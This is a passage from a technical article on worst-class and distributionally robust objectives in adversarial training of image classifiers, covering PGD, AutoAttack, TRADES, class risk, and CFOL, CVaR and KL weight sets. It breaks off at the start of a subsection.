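# Worst-class and distributionally robust objectives in adversarial training

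## Adversarial training and the gap between classes

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. The classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as *cat*, *ship* or *truck*. Networks trained in the ordinary way classify unaltered photographs well but do very badly on photographs altered slightly to fool them, even when a person could not see the alteration. Adversarial training partly corrects this by training the network on altered images. However, it minimizes the average loss over all of those images, which can be low even when the results on one class are very poor. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed minimizing the loss on the worst class instead, or on the worst mixture of classes within some limit (a form of distributionally robust optimization, or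 DRO). Their methods all modify standard adversarial training but keep its attacks, its datasets and most of its notation.

### Perturbations and the min-max problem

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which "small" means within a limit $\varepsilon$ under a chosen measure of distance. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y$, a valid image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and the classifier gives it a label other than $y$.

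Work on worst-class training mostly measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance) and sets $\varepsilon = 8/255$. A colour image stores three values for each pixel, the intensities of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The attacker may change every value in the image, 3,072 of them for a 32×32 image, but may move each one up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same limit as $\varepsilon = 8$, or round it to 0.031.

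Standard adversarial training goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who stated it as a min-max problem. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For each image, the inner maximum selects the permitted alteration that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. If that average came close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed on the training images. On photographs, the average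 stays far above zero.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the permitted range around $x$, PGD repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, then moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels each. To find out how much such a search misses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took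 as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better. The experiment supports this conclusion but does not prove it. Robey (2024) points out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that gradient-based attacks work well in practice but are not guaranteed to reach the true worst case.

The outer problem is handled more simply, with ordinary gradient steps. For each update, the training program draws a batch of images, attacks each one using the current network, and takes a gradient step on the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The attacks add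 computing time, since seven attack steps require seven extra forward and backward passes through the network for every update.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, which has to be stated because the figure depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, because the shorter attack missed some adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, so researchers usually test with more PGD steps than they train with.

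Extra PGD steps do not always help. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. When they divided a published defence's raw outputs by a constant, which does not change its decisions, PGD worked again and showed much more accurately how fragile the defence was.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, use different search methods, and Square Attack needs no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack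 has since become the common standard for evaluating defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 of them. When a paper on worst-class training reports both PGD and AutoAttack results, the AutoAttack figure is more reliable.

Robustness also has a cost in clean accuracy, and one widely used variant of adversarial training makes the exchange explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts: the images it gets wrong anyway, and the images it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

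$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version, whether or not the clean output is correct. The coefficient $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. Later papers often use TRADES with $\beta = 6$ as a baseline. The TRADES objective averages over all images, so it balances average clean accuracy against average robust accuracy and has no term for differences between classes.

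### The datasets

These experiments often use four datasets of small images. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number and format of images but 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. A single test image therefore changes its class's accuracy by one percentage point, so small differences between worst-class results on CIFAR-100 mean little.

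STL-10, from Stanford University, is modelled on CIFAR-10 but has larger images (96×96 pixels) and far fewer labelled ones. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on all four datasets, lists 500 training and 800 test images per class. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN, a set of digits from house numbers in Google Street View. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images in ten classes. Unlike the other three datasets, it is not exactly balanced, since neither total is divisible by ten.

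### Class risk and what the average hides

Zhi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by standard adversarial training with 10-step PGD and tested each class separately with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, a gap of 50.7 percentage points. The training set contained as many cats as ships, so the gap was not due to class imbalance.

Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy of any single class, and like the average, it depends on the attack. In their later comparison of methods, Zhi and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-18 has 49.6% robust accuracy on average and 22.0% on its worst class under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.0% and 18.8% under AutoAttack. The two drops are similar in absolute terms, but the worst class loses a much larger share of its accuracy.

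To connect this gap with the training objective, it helps to define a loss for each class. The class risk $R_k$ is the average loss on the examples of class $k$ after an attack has perturbed each of them. If class $k$ has $n_k$ training images,

$$R_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,k\big).$$

Now take the objective of standard adversarial training and sort its $n$ terms by class. The terms of class $k$ add up to $n_k R_k$, so with $K$ classes the objective is

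$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k R_k(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,R_k(\theta).$$

On a balanced dataset every $n_k$ equals $n/K$, and what remains is the plain average

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(\theta).$$

Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) make the same observation in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. They add that a maximum is never smaller than an average, so a low average guarantees little about the worst class.

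The coefficients in front of the $R_k$ are class weights, non-negative numbers $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that sum to one and fix how much each class counts in the training loss. Standard training on CIFAR-10 keeps every $p_k$ at 1/10, regardless of how well the model performs on each class. On SVHN, the weights match the frequencies of the digits.

The meaning of $R_k$ depends on the loss $\ell$. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $R_k$ is the robust error rate of the class, or one minus its robust accuracy. For the network with the 50.7-point gap, that would be about 0.28 for ships and 0.79 for cats on the test images. The gradient of the zero-one loss is zero almost everywhere, so training uses cross-entropy instead, and the two are only loosely related. A network that misclassifies an image has given the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy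 is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The cross-entropy risk of a class is therefore at least 0.69 times its robust error rate, and lowering the risk lowers an upper bound on the error rate. But the two measures can rank classes differently, because a class with a few very confident mistakes may have a higher cross-entropy than a class with many narrow ones.

Suppose that five classes are equally common and have robust error rates of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. The average is 0.50 and the worst class is at 0.80, a spread similar to the one between ships and cats. The average falls to 0.48 whether the best class's error drops from 0.30 to 0.20 or the worst class's error drops from 0.80 to 0.70.

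Suppose the network has limited capacity, so that improving its robustness on some classes reduces it on others, and consider two possible changes to the network. Change A makes the four better classes slightly more robust and the fifth less robust, while change B does the reverse.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
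| After change A | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.496 | 0.90 |
| After change B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.508 | 0.66 |

Change A lowers the average error rate but leaves the network wrong on nine out of ten attacked images of class 5. Change B raises the average by less than one percentage point but cuts the worst class's error rate from 0.80 to 0.66, with class 5 falling to 0.60 and class 4 becoming the worst class. Change A is therefore an improvement under the average, while change B is an improvement under an objective that minimizes the largest $R_k$.

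## The worst-class objective and the case for it

The worst-class objective replaces the average of the class risks with the largest of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\ R_k(\theta).$$

Written out in full, it contains three nested operations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,k\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attack on each image, as in standard adversarial training. The outer maximum is the choice of one class out of $K$. Pethick and colleagues call the problem min-max-max and treat the two maxima as one stronger attacker who chooses both the class and the perturbations. A worst-class method can keep the PGD attack unchanged and adjust only the weight on each class.

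*WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) adds the average risk over all classes as an extra entry in the outer maximum. The average never exceeds the largest class risk, so the extra entry does not change the quantity being minimized. It only lets the algorithm put weight on the average as well as on individual classes.

### From one class to a set of weights

A maximum over classes is awkward to optimize, because the worst class can switch abruptly from one training step to the next. The usual remedy is to rewrite it as a maximum over class weights:

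$$\max_{k}\ R_k(\theta)\;=\;\max_{p\in\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,R_k(\theta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the simplex, the set of all possible class weights. The sum on the right is a weighted average of the class risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest one when the worst class has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one class. For a fixed network, the weighted risk is linear in $p$, so it is highest at a corner. If two classes tie for worst, it is equally high all along the edge between them. With the five error rates used earlier, from 0.30 to 0.80, equal weights give a weighted error of 0.50, splitting the weight between the two worst classes gives 0.70, and putting it all on the worst gives 0.80.

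This equality holds for each network separately. The weights that produce the best network are usually not at a corner. As training lowers the risk of the worst class, that risk eventually equals the risk of a second class, and from then on lowering one may raise the other. Only weights split between the two classes will keep the network at that point. If the class risks were convex functions of $\theta$, the minimax theorem would (under mild conditions) guarantee a single fixed set of weights for which the worst-class solution also minimizes the weighted average. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and even in the convex case nobody knows the weights in advance. Algorithms for the worst-class objective therefore adjust $p$ during training. Some also restrict $p$ to part of the simplex, which gives an objective between the average and the maximum.

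### Related objectives

Several other objectives aim to narrow the gap between classes. *GF-Score* (2026), which surveys this work, lists methods that reweight classes and others that adapt attack strength to each class. These methods have different goals from the worst-class objective.

Equal accuracy across classes is a different goal, because a network can be equally inaccurate on every class. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) give a simple argument for minimizing the largest group error instead. Suppose a model has the same error $g$ on every group. The model that minimizes the largest group error then has error at most $g$ on every group. If its error is lower than $g$ on some group, the equal-error model achieved parity only by doing worse on that group than it had to. The argument assumes exact minimization over the same set of models, and it applies equally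 to classes.

Low variance has a similar defect. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes FAT, a method that adds a variance term to the training objective. An unusually good class raises the variance just as an unusually bad one does. In the five-class example, suppose the best class's error rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and nothing else changes. The variance falls from 0.033 to about 0.027, although no class has improved. The average error rises by 0.02, so the sum of average error and weighted variance would fall if the variance coefficient were above about 3.

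In cost-sensitive training, the trainer fixes the class weights in advance. Li and Liu tried this with TRADES on CIFAR-10, giving the weakest class a weight between 0.05 and 0.25 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.09%. Part of this gain came from starting at 0.05, half the weight the class would have under equal weighting. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both accuracies. The experiment shows that a good weight is hard to guess, even when only one weight varies.

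*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which minimizes average robust error under the constraint that no class's clean or robust error may exceed the average by more than a set margin. The experiments used margins of 5 and 7 percentage points. A network can satisfy this constraint partly by doing worse on the easy classes, which raises the average without lowering the largest class risk.

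### The argument for the objective

The case for training on the worst class rests on three premises:

1. An attacker can choose which class to attack, or the harm from errors falls on one class.
2. The worst class has errors that training can remove.
3. A lower risk on the training images carries over to new images.

Pethick and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on average accuracy with a street-sign recognizer that is 99% accurate but never recognizes a stop sign. With 100 equally common types of sign, a network would average 99% if it missed every stop sign and got all the others right. If an attacker can choose the class, their success rate is the worst class's robust error, regardless of the average. This error is about 79% for the ResNet-18 that Zhi and colleagues tested.

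However, real attackers usually want a particular outcome. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign has to attack stop signs, even if the network is weaker on parking signs. The worst-class objective treats errors on the two signs as equally serious. A trainer could weight each $R_k$ by the severity of the error before taking the maximum, but someone would have to choose the weights. An attacker who can choose the class may also be able to choose the image, so it is not obvious why the maximum should be over classes. A maximum over single images would cover that threat but would make training depend on a few strange or mislabelled pictures. If errors are equally harmful and inputs arrive at random, the average error is the expected harm, and the argument about attackers gives no reason to prefer the maximum.

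There is fairly good evidence that some of the worst class's errors can be removed. Xu and colleagues found that a network's clean error on cats was 11.3% after ordinary training and 34.8% after adversarial training, while on cars it rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. Much of the difficulty with cats therefore comes from adversarial training and not just from the pictures. They explain this with a model of two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions, in which the more spread-out class is harder to classify. In this model, the linear classifier with the lowest average clean error and the one with the lowest average robust error differ only in where they place the boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary towards the harder class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the other's, but class weights can move it back. Pethick and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their algorithm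 for the worst-class objective, class focused online learning (CFOL), raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.5% to 32.0%, while the average fell from 51.4% to 50.1%.

Xu and colleagues also provide the best evidence against relying on weights alone. For a single class, deer, they increased the weight on boundary error (images that a network classifies correctly until someone attacks them) by up to 4.5 times. The boundary error fell, but the clean error rose, so the extra weight mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. Allowing larger perturbations of deer during training worked better. This experiment weighted only one part of the loss, whereas CFOL weights all of it. But Xu and colleagues' baseline, which increased the weight on the class with the highest robust error, also lowered worst-class robust error only from 82.7% to 80.1%. FRL with both reweighting and larger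 perturbations lowered it to 69.5%. This suggests that some of the worst class's error can be removed, but reweighting may not be the best way to do it.

For the step from training images to new ones, Li and Liu prove a bound. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$ and the classes are equally large, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $f$ in the family satisfies

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{worst}}(f)+2B\,\max_k \mathfrak{R}_k+3B\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

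The left side is the worst class risk on new data, and $\hat R_{\text{worst}}$ is the same quantity on the training data. The term $\mathfrak{R}_k$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family could fit random labels on the images of class $k$. The last term depends on $n/K$, the number of images per class. With $\delta=0.05$ it is about $0.06B$ for CIFAR-10 and $0.18B$ for CIFAR-100. Diana and colleagues prove a similar result in which the precision depends on the size of the smallest group. So the worst class risk is harder to estimate than the average, but with thousands of images per class the uncertainty from the last term is modest.

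The complexity term is the larger problem. Deep networks can fit random labels, so $\mathfrak{R}_k$ can be large enough to make the bound useless. The bound also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, but cross-entropy has none. A network can lower its training risk by memorizing images, and weighting one group heavily may encourage this overfitting. The premise that low training risk carries over to new images has the weakest support of the three.

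### Hard cases

If training could not reduce the error of one class, the worst-class objective would keep its weight on that class and neglect the others, without helping any class. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a small example with two candidate models and two data distributions, one noise-free and one quite noisy. Minimizing the worst risk selects a model that falls up to 0.21 short of the best achievable result on one distribution, while the other model never falls more than 0.03 short. The paper proposes subtracting from each risk the lowest risk any model could reach on that distribution, then minimizing the largest remainder, or excess risk. The "regret" in the title refers to this excess, not to the regret of a sequence of choices. Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk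 Optimization*, developed a faster algorithm that estimates these lowest risks from samples.

Subtracting each group's lowest achievable risk does not help when the groups are classes. A network that labels every image "cat" never makes a mistake on cats, even under attack. The same holds for any other class, so the lowest achievable risk for each class is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The limit is on how low a network can make the risks of several classes at once.

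Two classes that look alike are the clearest case. Suppose that 60% of attacked cats and 60% of attacked dogs are indistinguishable to a network, which classifies all the others correctly. If it labels a share $q$ of the ambiguous images "cat", its error is $0.6(1-q)$ on cats and $0.6q$ on dogs. The average over the two classes is 0.30 for every $q$, so standard training can settle on errors of 0.48 on cats and 0.12 on dogs. The worst-class objective selects $q=0.5$, which gives 0.30 on both. This lowers the error on cats without raising the average, but no choice of weights can lower both errors below 0.30, because that requires better features. More weight on cats would make dogs the worst class, which may be why both of Li and Liu's figures fell when they raised the weight past 0.15.

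Mislabelled examples can cause the worst-class objective to make a network worse. Suppose that 10% of the training images labelled "cat" show something else. A network that recognizes every animal perfectly would then have an error of 0.10 on the class, and if no other class had as high a rate of wrong labels, "cat" would get the most weight. The network could lower its training error on the class only by memorizing the wrong labels or by calling more things cats, and both would make it worse. The worst-class objective does not distinguish a difficult class from a badly labelled one, so anyone who uses it should check the labels of the heavily weighted classes.

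The last case is a model that achieves equality by harming the easy classes. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that work on algorithmic fairness has often accepted it without justification. If all five classes in the example moved to an error of 0.80, the gap would vanish, but the worst-class objective would not change. Other classes can get worse without affecting the objective, as long as the largest risk stays the same.

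In principle, a tie-breaking rule can choose among models with the same worst-group error. Diana and colleagues set a limit on every group's error and minimize the overall error within it. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) allows only models that can't be improved for one group without harming another. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), Diana, Gill and colleagues consider minimizing the second-highest error next, then the third-highest, and so on, but find that the exact version is unstable. In their example, one model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another has errors just above 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The exact rule selects the first model. But if a trainer overestimates the lowest achievable maximum even slightly, the rule allows an even mixture of the two models, which raises the third-highest error from 0 to 0.25. No one can measure a deep network's class risks precisely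 enough to rule this out, so keeping some weight on the average is more practical.

### Hard examples and hard classes

A study of individual training images seems to support the opposite of worst-class training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (first published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) that the most difficult images damage robustness and should have less influence. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during the first 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then changed how training treated the difficult images and tested the networks with A³, a strong automatic attack. The following results are for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

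| Treatment | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Remove the 10,000 easiest images | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Remove the 10,000 hardest images | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Give hard images less weight | 86.10 | 53.20 |
| Soften all labels equally | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| Soften labels in proportion to difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

The last treatment is the paper's own method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS). Normally the network trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class. DPLS keeps that target for the easiest image and lowers it gradually to 0.5 for the hardest, spreading the remainder over the other classes. It also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points with PGD training.

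Two further experiments suggest that networks memorize the hardest images without learning anything general from them. A network that Lee and colleagues trained without the 5,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of about 0% on them, but including them in training raised this to as much as 100%. In the second experiment, they gave these images random labels. Robust accuracy on the test set fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, whereas removing the images raised it to 48.8%. The correct labels evidently contributed very little to robustness.

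Removing the hardest images from training conflicts to some extent with up-weighting hard classes, because those images come disproportionately from the hard classes. Removing them reduces those classes' share of the training loss, whereas a worst-class method increases it. Lee and colleagues tested whether this mattered. With TRADES, removing the hardest 5,000 images overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 500 from each class raised it only to 54.22%. The order was the same for all four measures of difficulty they tried. However, the differences were only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and the figures are averages over all classes, so a method that sacrificed the worst class could still do well on this test.

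Reducing the influence of hard images can, however, help hard classes, at least when the images stay in the training set with softer labels. Lee and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five easy classes and five hard ones (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). With PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 67.6% to 68.7% on the easy classes and from 36.0% to 39.4% on the hard ones. With TRADES, the gain on the hard classes was only 0.6 points.

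A class weight determines how much cats count compared with ships, while DPLS determines how confidently the network should fit each cat image, so a trainer could raise the weight of cats and still soften the labels of the most difficult ones. The study suggests a risk in worst-class training. Raising a class's weight also gives more weight to its hardest images, which already have the largest losses, and the network may respond by memorizing them. Whether adding DPLS would avoid this is an open question, since Lee and colleagues did not combine it with class weights and reported results for groups of five classes, not for the single worst one.

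## Limits on the class weights: the simplex, CVaR, KL and chi-squared sets

The idea of restricting the class weights to part of the simplex comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the expected loss under one distribution, normally that of the training set. DRO instead specifies a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set, and minimizes the largest expected loss that any of them gives:

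$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The distributions in $\mathcal{U}$ may differ in the images themselves, and standard adversarial training is a DRO problem of that kind, as Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) point out in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*. Class-based methods keep the usual attack on each image and let only the proportions of the classes vary. Each distribution then corresponds to one choice of class weights, and the problem becomes

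$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,R_k(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{P}\subseteq\Delta.$$

Standard adversarial training on a balanced dataset allows only the equal weights $u=(1/K,\dots,1/K)$, while the worst-class objective allows the whole simplex.

Some classes are badly labelled or cannot improve much, and a limit on the class weights stops them from taking all the weight. This is a better reason for a limit than the one in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, which argues that the whole simplex is too pessimistic. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* cites earlier findings that DRO often produces classifiers no better than ordinary training does, and that large networks need strong regularization before DRO helps their worst group. These findings are not decisive for adversarial training, because WAT uses the whole simplex and raised worst-class robust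 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.8% to 30.9% under AutoAttack in the experiments of Zhi and colleagues.

The sets below differ in shape as well as size. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and the other sets include a smaller triangle, a hexagon and a disc. The earlier five-class example, with error rates of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, shows how each shape affects the weights.

### A floor under every weight

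CFOL mixes its learned weights $q$ with equal weights:

$$p_k=\frac{\gamma}{K}+(1-\gamma)\,q_k .$$

Since $q$ can be any point in the simplex, this rule allows exactly those weights that are at least $\gamma/K$ for every class. The largest weighted risk is easy to find, because the fixed part always contributes the average and the free part can go entirely to the worst class:

$$\max_{p}\sum_k p_kR_k=\gamma\,\bar R+(1-\gamma)\max_k R_k ,$$

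where $\bar R$ is the average class risk. With $\gamma=0.5$, the example gives $0.5\times0.50+0.5\times0.80=0.65$. Four classes have weight 0.1 and the worst has 0.6.

CFOL estimates class risks from sampled images, and the floor ensures that it keeps sampling every class. The floor was not meant to restrict the weights to plausible distributions. It also adds an average term to the objective, which rises if an easy class gets worse, so CFOL has some protection against the levelling down that the pure maximum permits.

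### A cap on every weight: CVaR

A floor under every weight implies a ceiling. The other $K-1$ classes hold at least $(K-1)\gamma/K$ between them, so no class can have more than

$$c=1-\frac{(K-1)\gamma}{K}.$$

In the example $c=0.6$. Pethick and colleagues ask what happens if one keeps this ceiling and drops the floor. The result is a well-known measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of $K$ equally likely classes means giving none of them more than $1/(\alpha K)$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives

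$$\alpha=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)K+\gamma},$$

or one third for five classes and $\gamma=0.5$.

The worst-case weights are found by sorting the classes by risk and filling each one up to the cap, starting with the worst, until the weights sum to 1. In the example, the worst class gets 0.6 and the second-worst gets the remaining 0.4, so the weighted error is $0.6\times0.80+0.4\times0.60=0.72$. This is higher than CFOL's 0.65 because the CVaR set is larger. All weights that satisfy the floor also satisfy the cap, but the cap also allows a class to have zero weight. For three classes and $\gamma=0.5$, the floor leaves a small triangle inside the simplex, while the cap cuts off the three corners and leaves a hexagon.

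CVaR has a second form that needs no sorting. Take any number $\lambda$ and any weights that respect the cap. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_k p_kR_k=\lambda+\sum_k p_k(R_k-\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda+c\sum_k\max(R_k-\lambda,0).$$

The inequality holds because terms below zero can only reduce the sum, and each of the others has a weight of at most $c$. The bound is exact when $\lambda$ equals the risk of the class at which the weight runs out. So

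$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\lambda\Big\{\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{k=1}^K\max(R_k-\lambda,0)\Big\}.$$

In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.60, which gives $0.60+0.6\times0.20=0.72$, as before. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.50 would give 0.74, and 0.70 would give 0.76. This form, called the dual, turns the inner maximum into a minimum, so a training program can adjust $\lambda$ and the network's parameters together by gradient steps to minimize the objective.

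*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced label CVaR, the first application of CVaR to classes. It addresses imbalanced data, such as rare cancers or fraudulent card payments, rather than adversarial attacks. The weight on a class that makes up a share $f_k$ of the data is capped at $f_k/\alpha$, so common classes can receive more weight than rare ones. A variant lets $\alpha$ differ between classes.

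A single fixed set of weights is risky because the classifier may be judged by different ones. With two classes, the best classifier for given weights predicts class 1 whenever its probability exceeds a threshold set by those weights. The threshold is 1/2 with equal weights and 1/4 if errors on class 1 count three times as much. A classifier trained with equal weights but judged by the 3:1 weights therefore makes the wrong choice on every input whose probability of class 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2. More data would not correct this, which is the argument for training against a set of weights instead of a single choice.

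In experiments by Pethick and colleagues, label CVaR improved adversarial training only slightly, despite its larger uncertainty set. On CIFAR-10 it raised worst-class robust accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.5 points between repeated runs of standard training. CFOL raised it by 8.5 points. On STL-10, standard training reached 5.9%, label CVaR 6.5% and CFOL 12.3%.

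The two methods also find their weights differently, so the comparison does not show that the CVaR set is bad. Label CVaR computed the worst case afresh from each small batch, which gives noisy estimates, while CFOL changes its weights gradually. Matching the two sets also becomes less meaningful as the number of classes grows. With $\gamma=0.5$, the cap is $(K+1)/(2K)$, which is always slightly more than one half. CVaR therefore puts all its weight on the two worst classes whether there are five classes or a hundred, while CFOL's floor still spreads half of the weight equally across all classes.

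### Kullback–Leibler sets

Instead of bounding each weight separately, one can bound the distance between the weights as a whole and equal weights. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It is not symmetric, so there are two possible sets. One limits

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\sum_k p_k\ln(Kp_k)\le\tau .$$

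The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the worst-case weights. At the maximum, the gain from adding a little weight to class $k$, which is $R_k$, must equal a constant plus a multiple of the rate at which the divergence grows, which is $\ln(Kp_k)+1$. Solving for $p_k$ gives

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(sR_k)}{\sum_j\exp(sR_j)},$$

where the strength $s$ depends on $\tau$. A larger radius allows a larger $s$ and concentrates the weight on the worst classes. With $s=5$, the weights in the example are 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.58, the weighted error is about 0.67, and the divergence from equal weights is about 0.42. (Hedge, the algorithm on which CFOL and WAT build, also produces exponential weights, but from losses accumulated over many rounds.)

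Fixing the radius and fixing $s$ have different effects when the risks change scale. If every class risk doubled, the worst-case weights within a given radius would stay the same, because the same weights would still give the largest sum. With $s$ fixed at 5, the weights would become much more concentrated. Zhi and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that replace the limit on the divergence with a penalty. These methods often hold the penalty coefficient constant, which amounts to fixing $s$, whereas under a true limit the coefficient would change with the risks.

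The other set reverses the order:

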